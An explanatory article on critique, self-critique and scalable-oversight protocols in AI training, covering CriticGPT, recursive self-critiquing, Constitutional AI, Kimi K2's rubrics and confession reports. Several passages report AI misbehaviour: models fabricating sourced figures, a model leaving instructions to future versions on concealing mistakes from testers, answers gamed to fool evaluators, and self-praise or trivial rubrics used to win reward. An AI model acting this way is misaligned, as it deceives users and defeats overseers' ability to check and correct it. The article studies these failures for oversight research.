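# Critique and self-critique protocols in AI training and oversight

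## What a critique protocol is

A critique protocol is a procedure in which an AI system looks for flaws in an answer, either to help a person or another model judge the answer better or to help the model that wrote it improve it. The answer may be code, a proof, a summary or a reply to a question. Developers use critique protocols during training, and also afterwards, when people have to decide whether to accept a model's output.

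### Why judgments of AI output need help

Much of the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant relies on judgments of its outputs. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: developers train a model that can follow questions, collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, and then adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. People cannot rate every answer during the last step, so developers use a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and returns a single score. They fit it to the recorded preferences so that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a number between 0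 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same process but takes the preferences from a language model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but low in bias, and AI preferences are the reverse.

The reward model learns from raters' judgments, so if raters approve answers whose flaws they cannot see, it learns to score such answers highly. Training then pushes the model being trained towards producing more of them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a model might learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are wrong in ways that exploit human biases. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that they had found hundreds of errors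 in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

In some fields, a program can replace the human rater by comparing the final number in a maths answer with the known solution, or by running code against tests. But as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wrong reasoning can produce a right number. A proof also has no final number to compare. Creative writing and scientific experiment design usually have no such automatic check, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that training in these areas relies heavily on flawed human labels and model ratings.

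Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes its two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focus on the scarcity of human oversight, which has to stretch across a whole training run. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focus on the possibility that systems may be better than their overseers at the task. A critic could help with the first difficulty by saving the judge time, and with the second by pointing to something the judge would never have found. Both uses depend on an assumption Saunders and colleagues state explicitly, that checking a criticism is easier than judging the answer unaided, just as confirming a bug is easier than finding one.

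### The three roles, on a small example

Suppose someone asks for a Python function that returns `True` when a list of numbers is in ascending order and `False` otherwise. A model writes this:

```python
def is_sorted(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs) - 2):
        if xs[i] > xs[i + 1]:
            return False
    return True
```

The function compares each number with its right-hand neighbour but never checks the last pair. A list of n numbers has n − 1 neighbouring pairs, and the loop runs only n − 2 times. The function gives the right result for `[1, 2, 3]` and `[3, 1, 2]`, but it wrongly returns `True` for `[1, 3, 2]`. Somebody who tries two or three lists and sees sensible results could easily approve it.

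The model that wrote the function is the answerer. A critic reads the request and the function and writes, "The loop never compares the last two numbers, so `[1, 3, 2]` passes as sorted." The judge reads all of this and gives a verdict. The judge may be a person or a model. Experimenters often use a weaker model to stand in for a person who knows less than the system under supervision. In this case the judge needs little skill, because running the function once on the critic's list shows whether the critique is right.

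One model can fill several of these roles. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, use the term self-critique for a model's assessment of its own outputs. Saunders and colleagues trained single models to answer questions, judge whether an answer has a flaw, write a critique, judge whether a critique is valid, and revise the answer in response. In OpenAI's Codex, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it as separate tasks, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

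### How a critic goes wrong

Suppose the critic instead writes: "`xs[i + 1]` runs past the end of the list, so the function crashes." The claim is plausible because loops like this often have that bug, but this one does not. This is a false alarm, a reported flaw that the answer does not have. If the critic instead passes the function as correct, the error is a missed flaw. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A critic that comments on everything will miss few flaws but raise many false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to contain imaginary bugs and nitpicks.

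*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses two further terms, discriminability and helpfulness, to describe how good a critic is. Discriminability is how well the critic's verdicts separate correct answers from incorrect ones. In the example, a critic could be given both the faulty function and a repaired version with `len(xs) - 1` in the loop. A critic that rejects both is right about the faulty one, and a critic that guesses at random is right about it half the time, but neither can tell the versions apart. Helpfulness is how much a criticism improves the answer when the answerer revises it. "The last pair goes unchecked" is more helpful than "There is a mistake somewhere in the loop" because it identifies the error so specifically that the repair is nearly obvious, though both criticisms express the right verdict.

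A critic can also reach the right verdict for a false reason, for example by rejecting the faulty function because it supposedly crashes. A measure based only on verdicts will count this as a success. Shao and colleagues encountered this problem with their proof checker, which could earn full reward for predicting a proof's score while inventing the errors behind it. They added another model to critique the critique, checking whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score.

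The vocabulary in the literature is confusing. Elasky and colleagues use "false positive" to mean that a judge endorses a wrong answer, which is nearly the opposite of a false alarm by the critic. Saunders and colleagues call a criticism "helpful" if it points out a legitimate shortcoming, whether or not it leads to a better revision.

### What people do with a criticism

The most obvious use is to inform a verdict. A correct criticism leads the judge to reject the faulty `is_sorted`. A false alarm costs the judge a few minutes if the judge tests it, and costs the user a good function if the judge simply believes it. Trębacz and colleagues put this into a formula when they built a code reviewer for working programmers. A comment is worth showing to the extent that it maximises

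P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose catching a real bug early saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 5, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. A comment with a 10% chance saves 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the programmer would be better off without it. The break-even point is just over 20%. The real figures vary a great deal (a missed flaw in a payment system can do far more harm than one in a private notebook), so Trębacz and colleagues let users adjust the setting. By default, they accepted somewhat more missed flaws in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms.

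Developers can also turn criticism into a training reward. Shao and colleagues' checker lists the problems in a proof and then assigns a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic and minor errors, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If `is_sorted` went through the same procedure, a correct criticism would give the faulty version a low score, and the answerer would become more likely to write loops that reach the end of the list. If the critic missed the flaw, the faulty version would get the same score as the repaired one, and training would not favor either.

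Which error matters more depends on whether a critic is used in training or shipped as a reviewer. Elasky and colleagues argue that, in training, approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Trębacz and colleagues also tolerate an over-sensitive checker during training, but they want the opposite from the reviewer they ship, and they think a single critic for both purposes risks failing at both. I think Elasky and colleagues slightly understate the harm of false alarms, because a model under enough pressure to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may become overly cautious or stylised, as the OpenAI team warns.

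Lastly, a criticism can guide a revision. The answerer reads the criticism and writes a new answer, and the process can repeat. *ReCrit* (2026) labels the four possible outcomes correction (wrong becomes right), robustness (right stays right), boundary (wrong stays wrong) and sycophancy (right becomes wrong). Sycophancy could easily occur in the running example, where the repaired function's loop uses `len(xs) - 1`. If a critic falsely claims that `xs[i + 1]` runs past the end, an answerer that defers to the critic will shorten the loop by one and bring back the original bug.

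For this reason, some researchers score a criticism by the revisions it leads to. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses the proportion of revised answers that are preferred to the first answer. This is a sensible measure of helpfulness, but it still depends on somebody's preference between two answers. A judge who cannot see that the first answer leaves the last pair unchecked will give no credit to the criticism that fixed the error.

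In practice, developers combine these uses. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises answers using a list of written principles, and the developers then train on the revised answers. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF. Shao and colleagues used their checker as a reward, then used its criticisms to guide revision, with up to 16 rounds on the hardest problems. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Human experts marked its answers, so the score does not depend on the checker.

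### Protocols built on argument

Some protocols give the judge an argument to follow. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone who asks a chatbot a question and then questions it about the reply is already close to consultancy. In debate, two models argue before the judge, and in the classic form they defend opposite answers. Elasky and colleagues study a proposer-critic protocol, where one model answers, a second agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a judge decides.

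*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* claims that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. That may well be true of debate, but it is hard to maintain for critics in general. By October 2025, according to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company, and programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The 52.7% shows how often programmers found the comments worth acting on, but not how often the comments were right.

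### Where the field divides

Researchers disagree about whether the critic should be a separate model. Luo and colleagues found self-critique especially difficult for the models of 2023. An intuitive explanation is that a model that could see the flaw would presumably not have written it. However, finding a fault can take much less work than avoiding every fault, so a model may catch on a second reading what it missed while writing. But a model that shares the answerer's blind spots may read the loop in `is_sorted` twice and miss the flaw both times.

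They also disagree about whether the protocol should assign the critic a side. A model told to attack the repaired `is_sorted` has to make up a flaw. A model that is free to agree avoids that, but it can also approve the faulty version, and then the judge hears no objection. The choice also affects experiments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every task when they told the consultant at random which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a consultant to argue for an answer it would reject makes consultancy look worse than it is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes dropping the fixed sides and having the two experts look for the truth together.

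What to reward a critic for is just as contested. A critic rewarded only for correct verdicts may make up its reasons for them. Xi and colleagues found that a critic rewarded only on the basis of the revised answer tended either to leave errors uncorrected or to change answers that were already right.

All of this assumes that the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In two of them, adding a critic brought no measurable gain, and the judge did much less checking of its own. Given `[1, 3, 2]`, such a judge would note that the critic disagreed without running the function, so its verdict would be only as good as the critic's.

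## The case for a separate critic

The argument for a separate critic assumes that avoiding a flaw while writing an answer is harder than finding it afterwards, and that finding it is harder than recognising it once somebody has pointed it out. If so, a judge who could neither write the answer nor find its flaws can still oversee the model that wrote it, as long as a critic points out the flaws. Saunders and colleagues made this argument in 2022, and OpenAI's later work on code builds on it.

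### Why checking should be easier than producing

In one puzzle that Saunders and colleagues gave their models, solving the problem is harder than finding a flaw in a solution, which is harder than recognising the flaw once it is pointed out. The answerer gets a logical formula made of clauses such as "g is false, or f is true, or a is true", and must set every variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for all large formulas. A critic can find a flaw in a proposed solution by checking the clauses until one fails. A judge who is told that the clause above fails only has to look up three values. If g is true while f and a are false, the judge can reject the solution without reading the rest of the formula.

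Saunders and colleagues connect this to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they need. In their analogy, a person is a computer with limited time and a model is a computer without limits. A model trained on human demonstrations can learn to solve only problems people can already solve, while one trained on human ratings can also learn to solve problems whose solutions people can check. Adding a critic could extend training to problems of the form "is there an answer to which no valid objection exists?", because the person would only have to assess one objection at a time. A critic of the critic would extend the range again, as would each further level of critics.

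The analogy assumes a critic that finds a valid objection whenever there is one. A real critic gets only a handful of attempts, so experiments are needed to measure how much it finds. In code, Trębacz and colleagues found some support for the idea that finding flaws takes less computation than avoiding them. Writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting a bad one may take a few well-chosen guesses. They varied the computation available to their reviewer and found that even a small fraction of what the model that wrote the code had used was enough to catch a large share of the serious issues that programmers had already confirmed. However, as they reduced the reviewer's computation, performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, which is a problem for using such reviewers to oversee models. The test set also contained only issues that people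 had identified, so the results don't measure how well the reviewer catches flaws that people would never find.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues chose topic-based summarisation for their main experiment. In this task, the answerer summarises what a passage says about one topic. For example, they asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. A model replied that the story took place in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that this answer should mention that the setting is a video game (the king was a character from Minecraft).

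The researchers collected the training data in rounds. Paid labellers first wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about some 2,000 passages, and the researchers trained a model on these. Labellers then criticised and corrected that model's summaries. The researchers trained a new model on all the tasks together, and labellers judged whether its critiques were valid. The researchers trained the models only to imitate what labellers had written, without reinforcement learning. As they acknowledge, a critic trained this way is unlikely to raise an objection that no labeller would have thought of.

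In the test, labellers had to list every flaw they could find in a summary. In half of the conditions, they also saw eight critiques from the model. The summary was written by the model, by a person doing the task honestly, or by a person who had deliberately hidden a flaw in it. Labellers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer, mostly because they had more to write down. On the model's own summaries, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% without the critiques, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

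People who see a list of criticisms may just accept bad ones. The deliberately misleading summaries help to rule this out, because their writers recorded the flaw in each one. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The researchers also judged 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted labellers', so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

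This is good evidence that a critic helps people find flaws, but the labellers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws when given eight critiques. The labellers were not much weaker than the system they were judging. The task took them ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues warn that gains on an easy task might not carry over to a hard one.

The researchers compared five models of different capability and found that larger models' summaries are harder to criticise. Fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries seemed flawless to labellers, compared with over 30% of the best models'. Some of this is real improvement, but it can't all be, since the same kind of labeller overlooked flaws in many summaries until a critic pointed them out. Even among summaries in which labellers had found a flaw, critics had more trouble criticising those from larger models.

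Larger models were also better critics, and on summaries this outweighed the greater difficulty of criticising their output, so the largest models were the best at criticising their own work. If that trend were general, oversight could keep pace with capability. But Saunders and colleagues found less clear results on their synthetic puzzles, saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold after both the answerer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

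### Flaws that a model detects but does not state

A critic is only useful to a judge if it can put the flaw into words. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model:

- Generation (G) is the quality of an ordinary answer.
- Discrimination (D) is the quality of the answer the model keeps when it writes two and picks the one it rates as less likely to be flawed.
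- Critique (C) is the quality of the answer that survives when the model writes two and criticises each, a person checks the criticisms, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism wins.

Each procedure ends in an answer, so labellers can compare all three on one scale. Against a fresh ordinary answer, G wins half the time by definition, and a perfect choice between two answers would win 75% of the time. If D won 62% and C won 57%, the generator-discriminator gap would be 12 points, the generator-critique gap 7 and the critique-discriminator gap 5. (These three figures are made up for illustration.)

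The first two gaps were positive on every task that the models could do at all. A positive generator-discriminator gap means a model can tell its better answers from its worse ones, and a positive generator-critique gap means its critiques let a person tell them apart too. The generator-critique gap matters most for training because if a model can write good answers but can't explain what is wrong with the bad ones, people will reward some of the bad ones.

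The critique-discriminator gap varied by task. It was positive for summaries and the logic puzzle, so the models were better at detecting poor answers than at describing their flaws. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew. It was negative on six-digit addition and a reading comprehension test. A negative gap is possible because a critic can raise a low-confidence objection and leave the person to reject it, whereas a discriminator gets no such help.

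Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. If so, a judge could receive no objection to an answer that the critic itself would have marked as flawed. But they also offer a more mundane explanation, that a discriminator might have learned to associate a labeller's writing style with poor summaries, without detecting any particular flaw.

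McAleese and colleagues later found a mismatch in the other direction, with critics catching bugs that classifiers missed. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A discriminator's score is therefore a poor upper bound on what a critic could point out, and the gap between them is hard to interpret as a measure of how much a model knows but leaves out of its critiques.

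### CriticGPT

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. They trained CriticGPT specifically to criticise, starting from the same GPT-4 checkpoint as the versions of ChatGPT in the study.

Training a critic on human ratings is difficult because the raters may not know whether an obscure objection is correct, or whether the critic has missed something worse. To address this, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as though they had caught it in a review. The contractors also tried to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and because they knew about the bug, they could easily see which critiques had found it. The researchers fitted a reward model to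 the overall rankings and trained the critic to score highly on it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less often about which critique was better.

A search procedure then let the researchers choose how thorough the critic should be. They forced the model to start a comment by quoting a piece of the code, sampled four continuations, kept the two that the reward model scored highest, and repeated this for four rounds. This gave 28 candidate critiques. They selected the one with the highest value of

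reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages.

If λ is 0.1, a critique with two comments and a score of 1.0 beats one with five comments and a score of 0.4, by 1.2 to 0.9. If λ is 0.3, the longer critique wins by 1.9 to 1.6. Raising λ catches more bugs but also produces more false alarms, and changing it doesn't require retraining the model. The team did not know which value would produce the best training data for ChatGPT. Testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training, which they considered too expensive.

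The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, as did ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 62.8% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally. The result for natural bugs is more relevant, because inserted bugs resemble the training data and CriticGPT had learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare in that data. However, a human rater had already noticed each of the natural bugs, so the comparison excludes the flaws that people miss, which are the ones they most need a critic to find.

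The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to work from. Raters preferred the resulting critiques to those of unassisted contractors 60.4% of the time, so by this measure the team did no better than CriticGPT alone. The teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT and made up fewer problems, although contractors working alone made up the fewest. Contractors often deleted comments from the draft and rarely added their own. This fits the case for a critic, which depends on the model finding problems and the person recognising which are real. However, OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

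CriticGPT also helped show people where to look for errors, including in training data rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem in one of these answers, a person who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters working without critiques rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two groups of answers differ because CriticGPT selected the first, and reading the critique may have swayed some reviewers. I would still count the result in CriticGPT's favour, since a critic is meant to pick out suspect answers.

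Nearly all of these results count flaws found or compare critiques, whereas a judge has to reach a verdict. McAleese and colleagues tested verdicts once, on competition programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to say which was which without running them. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search procedure, made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that this was due to an imbalance in computation. They had sampled many solutions to get pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. The result is still relevant to training, which has a similar imbalance if it searches through many answers for ones that a judge will approve.

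### Criticising the criticism

If a critique is too hard to assess, the judge could get help assessing it too. Wen, Lou and colleagues propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025, revised January 2026) that a critique of a critique is easier than a critique, and that the same holds at every further level. They compare this to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments instead of going through all the details.

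In one protocol, a first-order critic reads two answers to a question and gives its own answer with reasons. A second-order critic reads two of these critiques together with the original answers, then gives its own answer. A third-order critic does the same with two second-order critiques. Since every level produces an answer to the original question, researchers can compare accuracy across levels directly.

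More levels of critique also take more work, and several people will often answer a question better than one person, however they are organised. Wen and colleagues count each answer or critique as one unit of effort. A first-order critique takes three units (two answers and the critique), a second-order critique takes five, and a third-order critique takes seven. They compare each with a majority vote at a lower level that uses the same total effort.

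In the human-human experiments, 32 graduates worked on 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows the better of two equal-effort votes, one among plain answers and one among first-order critiques.

| Task | Single answer | Critique | Critique of critique | Best equal-effort vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
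| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Most of the apparent gain in the first three columns disappears in the fourth. With 64 questions, each is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so only mathematics shows an advantage of more than one question over the best vote. Third-order critiques, which the researchers tried on two tasks, did somewhat better. They reached 67.2% in English against 63.3% for the best vote, and 93.8% in mathematics against 91.2%, a lead of about two questions on each task.

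There is stronger evidence that the higher levels are easier. People spent less time on second-order critiques than on plain answers in four of the five tasks, and their confidence rose in all five. In the Chinese reading task, the time fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3.

In the human-AI experiments, the same people judged Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on mathematics and English questions that the models answered more accurately than the people did. This is much closer to a weak judge overseeing a strong model. On the English test, people got 34.4% right by themselves and 67.2% right when they judged the larger model's answers. Most of that gain is unremarkable, because they could have matched the model's own accuracy of 65.6% by copying its answers. It is more informative to compare people's accuracy with that of the outputs they judged. People were more accurate in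 ten of twelve comparisons, by between 1.6 and 8.6 points, and slightly less accurate in the other two. Wen and colleagues compare these results with the accuracy of the model's previous step, not with an equal-effort vote.

Extra levels of critique did not reliably help here. Accuracy fell between the second and third order in three of the four pairings of model and subject. With the larger model in mathematics, for example, people were right 68.8% of the time when judging answers, 70.3% when judging critiques and 65.6% when judging critiques of critiques.

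The gains mostly failed to appear when models did everything. Across most models and datasets, critiques of any order did not reliably beat the accuracy of the first answers. A further analysis covered only harder questions, which a model had answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. Qwen2.5 14B improved slowly on competition mathematics, from 31.7% to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% at successive levels. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B rose from 24.7% to 40.0% with one critique, then fell to 34.7% and rose again to 37.3%. These are small models from 2024 that nobody had trained for this protocol, and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train critics, so the failure may not be permanent.

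### Whether easier steps lead to a correct verdict

Wen and colleagues also broke down the AI-AI results by whether the critic's two inputs were right. Qwen2.5 14B's first-order critiques were right 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 55.5% when only one was, and 1.1% when neither was. The results at higher orders were much the same. When both inputs were wrong, Gemma 2 9B still got the right answer in 13.6% of cases at the first order, but only 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third.

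A little arithmetic explains why stacking levels did so little. Let each of two independent inputs be right with probability p. A critic that accepts whatever the inputs agree on, and tosses a coin when they disagree, is right with probability

p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p.

The output is as accurate as each input was, and adding more levels would not change that. Accuracy improves only if the critic does better than chance when the inputs disagree, or detects when they agree on something false. With p at 50%, the figures for Qwen2.5 14B give an accuracy of about 52.6%, a gain of less than three points.

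Making each step easier does not guarantee a correct verdict. An upper level is easy because the level below has done some of the work, and it stays easy even if that work was bad. A judge can, at least in principle, deal with a false alarm by checking it, but has nothing to check when the critic misses a flaw. If a critic finds 60% of flaws and the judge recognises 95% of those, the judge will catch 57% of all flaws. Even a perfect judge would catch only 60%, unless it also found flaws in the answer unaided, which is the hard task the critic was supposed to take over.

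In one of the human-AI results, the task became easier but accuracy did not improve. When people judged the smaller model in English, moving from second-order to third-order critiques cut the average time from 18.1 to 16.5 minutes and slightly raised their confidence, while accuracy dropped from 67.2% to 64.1%. The drop is small and could easily be chance.

The human-AI experiments also leave out the worst case, which is a question that the model always gets wrong. Wen and colleagues removed these questions, along with those the model always got right, because they wanted its outputs to vary. When a model always gets a question wrong, its critiques are likely to repeat the mistake at every level, and a person who can't solve the problem would have little reason to doubt them.

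For some tasks, checking an answer may be no easier than producing one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Checking the answer may raise complex economic questions, and checking those may require predictions about the effects of climate change. Breaking the evaluation into parts does not help if those parts are just as hard.

The case for a critic is therefore strongest for flaws that someone can point to and check independently, like the failing list in the `is_sorted` example, and weakest for flaws that the critic shares with the answerer. A critic from a different model family might share fewer of them. These experiments can't settle that, because whenever a model criticised a model's answer, the critic was either the same model or a closely related one.

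## The case for self-critique

A model that reviews its own answer has already worked through the task, though it may still have the blind spots it had when answering. Barak, Wu and colleagues point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) that such a model can draw on the internal computations behind its answer, including reasoning it never put into words. A separate critic sees only the text. If the model that wrote `is_sorted` chose `len(xs) - 2` because it was unsure where the list ended, some trace of that doubt may still be available to it when asked to check the loop.

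Self-critique also takes few extra resources. Developers don't need to train or run a second model, and they can get the criticism with one more request in the same conversation.

The most interesting argument for self-critique is that a model may have information about faults that its answer doesn't disclose. Saunders and colleagues' summarisers were better at detecting poor answers than at describing what was wrong with them. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes more blatant cases that OpenAI has since disclosed. One model could not find some earnings figures for a California county, so it made them up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions for future versions of itself on how to conceal mistakes from testers. In cases like these, the model doesn't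 need help finding the fault, and the difficulty is getting it to report the fault honestly, since there is evidence that models are lenient towards their own outputs.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without having people label which answers were harmful. They wrote 16 principles and had a model use them to critique and correct its own answers.

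They started with a model that had learned only to be helpful, and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. In one example, somebody asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. The researchers pick a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its answer accordingly, for example by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal. The model replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
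2. They ask the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
3. They repeat both steps on the revised answer with another random principle, until they have four revisions for each request.
4. They discard the critiques and fine-tune a pretrained model on the requests and revisions, so that it learns to give the revised kind of answer straight away. They also mix in ordinary helpful answers, to keep the model useful.

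People wrote 42,496 of the requests, and a model generated another 140,335. Each request had four revisions, so 16 principles and a few worked examples yielded about 731,000 revised answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. A feedback model chooses between them according to a principle, such as which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers normalize its probabilities for options A and B into a label, so probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B become a label that is 75% in favour of A. They train a reward model on these labels and human judgments of helpfulness, then run reinforcement learning as in RLHF. This stage is not strictly self-critique, because the feedback model is typically a plain pretrained model instead of the one being trained.

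The researchers also tried letting the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. It then nearly always gave probabilities close to 0 or 100%. Training on such confident labels made the assistant's responses more extreme, so the researchers limited the labels to between 40% and 60%.

Crowdworkers, who were instructed to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones, rated the resulting assistants as significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback. But too much training produced assistants that were overly harsh, or that told most users who made harmful requests that they were valued and cared for.

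These results are for the whole method. To test whether the critique step helped, Bai and colleagues also had models revise their answers without criticising them first. They scored both kinds of revision with a reward model fitted to human judgments of harmlessness. Writing a critique first led to better revisions from small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The researchers also read critiques by their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found many of them inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

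In the larger models, the improvement probably came mostly from the instruction to revise rather than from the critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critique because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That is a weak reason if the critique is often wrong and the model revises just as well without it, because readers then learn little from it about why the answer changed.

Harmful content is also unusually easy for a model to critique in its own output. The first model answered the wifi question badly because it hadn't been trained to avoid harm, and it identified the problem as soon as it was asked. The bug in `is_sorted` is harder to critique because the model may lack the knowledge needed to find it.

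In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, which applies a similar loop without any training. One model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and revises it, over several rounds. Self-Refine popularised self-critique as a way of prompting models, but much of the later work builds the critique into training.

### Kimi K2's rubrics

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used self-critique as a training reward for Kimi K2, released in 2025. For creative writing and open-ended questions, which no program could mark, the model acted as its own critic, according to Kimi's own summary.

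People write the rubrics that the critic applies. Three core rubrics cover whether an answer is clear and relevant, whether it keeps the conversation flowing, and whether it stays objective and grounded. Two more rules forbid answers from opening with a compliment to the user and from explaining why they are good. Without the second rule, the answering model could learn to win comparisons by praising its own answers, because the critic reads that praise too. Moonshot's data team also writes rubrics for particular kinds of instruction.

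For each request, K2 writes several answers. The critic, which is also K2, compares them in pairs against the rubrics and ranks them. The training formula uses the difference between an answer's reward and the average for its group, r − r̄, so answers that score above average become more likely. This gives some protection against leniency. If the critic adds the same bonus b to every one of its own answers, the result is

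(r + b) − (r̄ + b) = r − r̄,

and the bonus has no effect. The protection doesn't extend to a critic that overlooks a particular flaw or likes a particular style, because such a bias favours some answers over others.

Moonshot tries to correct biases of that kind by using tasks with checkable results. K2 first learns to judge from existing preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on K2's latest answers to problems that a program can mark. If the critic prefers a wrong solution to a right one, the program's result corrects it. Training on the latest answers also helps the critic keep up as K2's outputs change. Moonshot expects the improved judgment to carry over to subjective tasks, but a critic can get better at spotting algebra mistakes without getting better at judging a short story. K2 won 85% of its comparisons on a creative writing benchmark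 judged by another model. That result reflects all of K2's training, so it is hard to know how much self-critique contributed.

Moonshot acknowledges that the rules against hedging and the preference for a single clear answer may reward confidence where caution would be better. An answer that includes "I might be wrong about this" can rank below one that leaves out the same doubt.

Some researchers let the model write the rubric as well. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model first writes criteria for a good answer and then tries to meet them. The model could earn an easy reward by writing a few trivial criteria, so the researchers also reward it for satisfying a reference rubric that it did not write. Shao and colleagues' mathematics model, which learns to assess its own proofs, likewise depends on an external standard.

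### Confessions

If a model knows that it has cut a corner, asking it to criticise its answer creates a conflict of interest, because an honest criticism could cost it reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way around this. The model first answers as usual. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer and not the user, then asks it for a report that contains:

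- every instruction and objective that the answer should have satisfied, including implicit ones;
- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each of them;
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls.

A separate reward model scores only the report, based on how complete its list is, how accurate its analysis is and how well it covers uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test and admits it therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and is also rewarded for admitting it.

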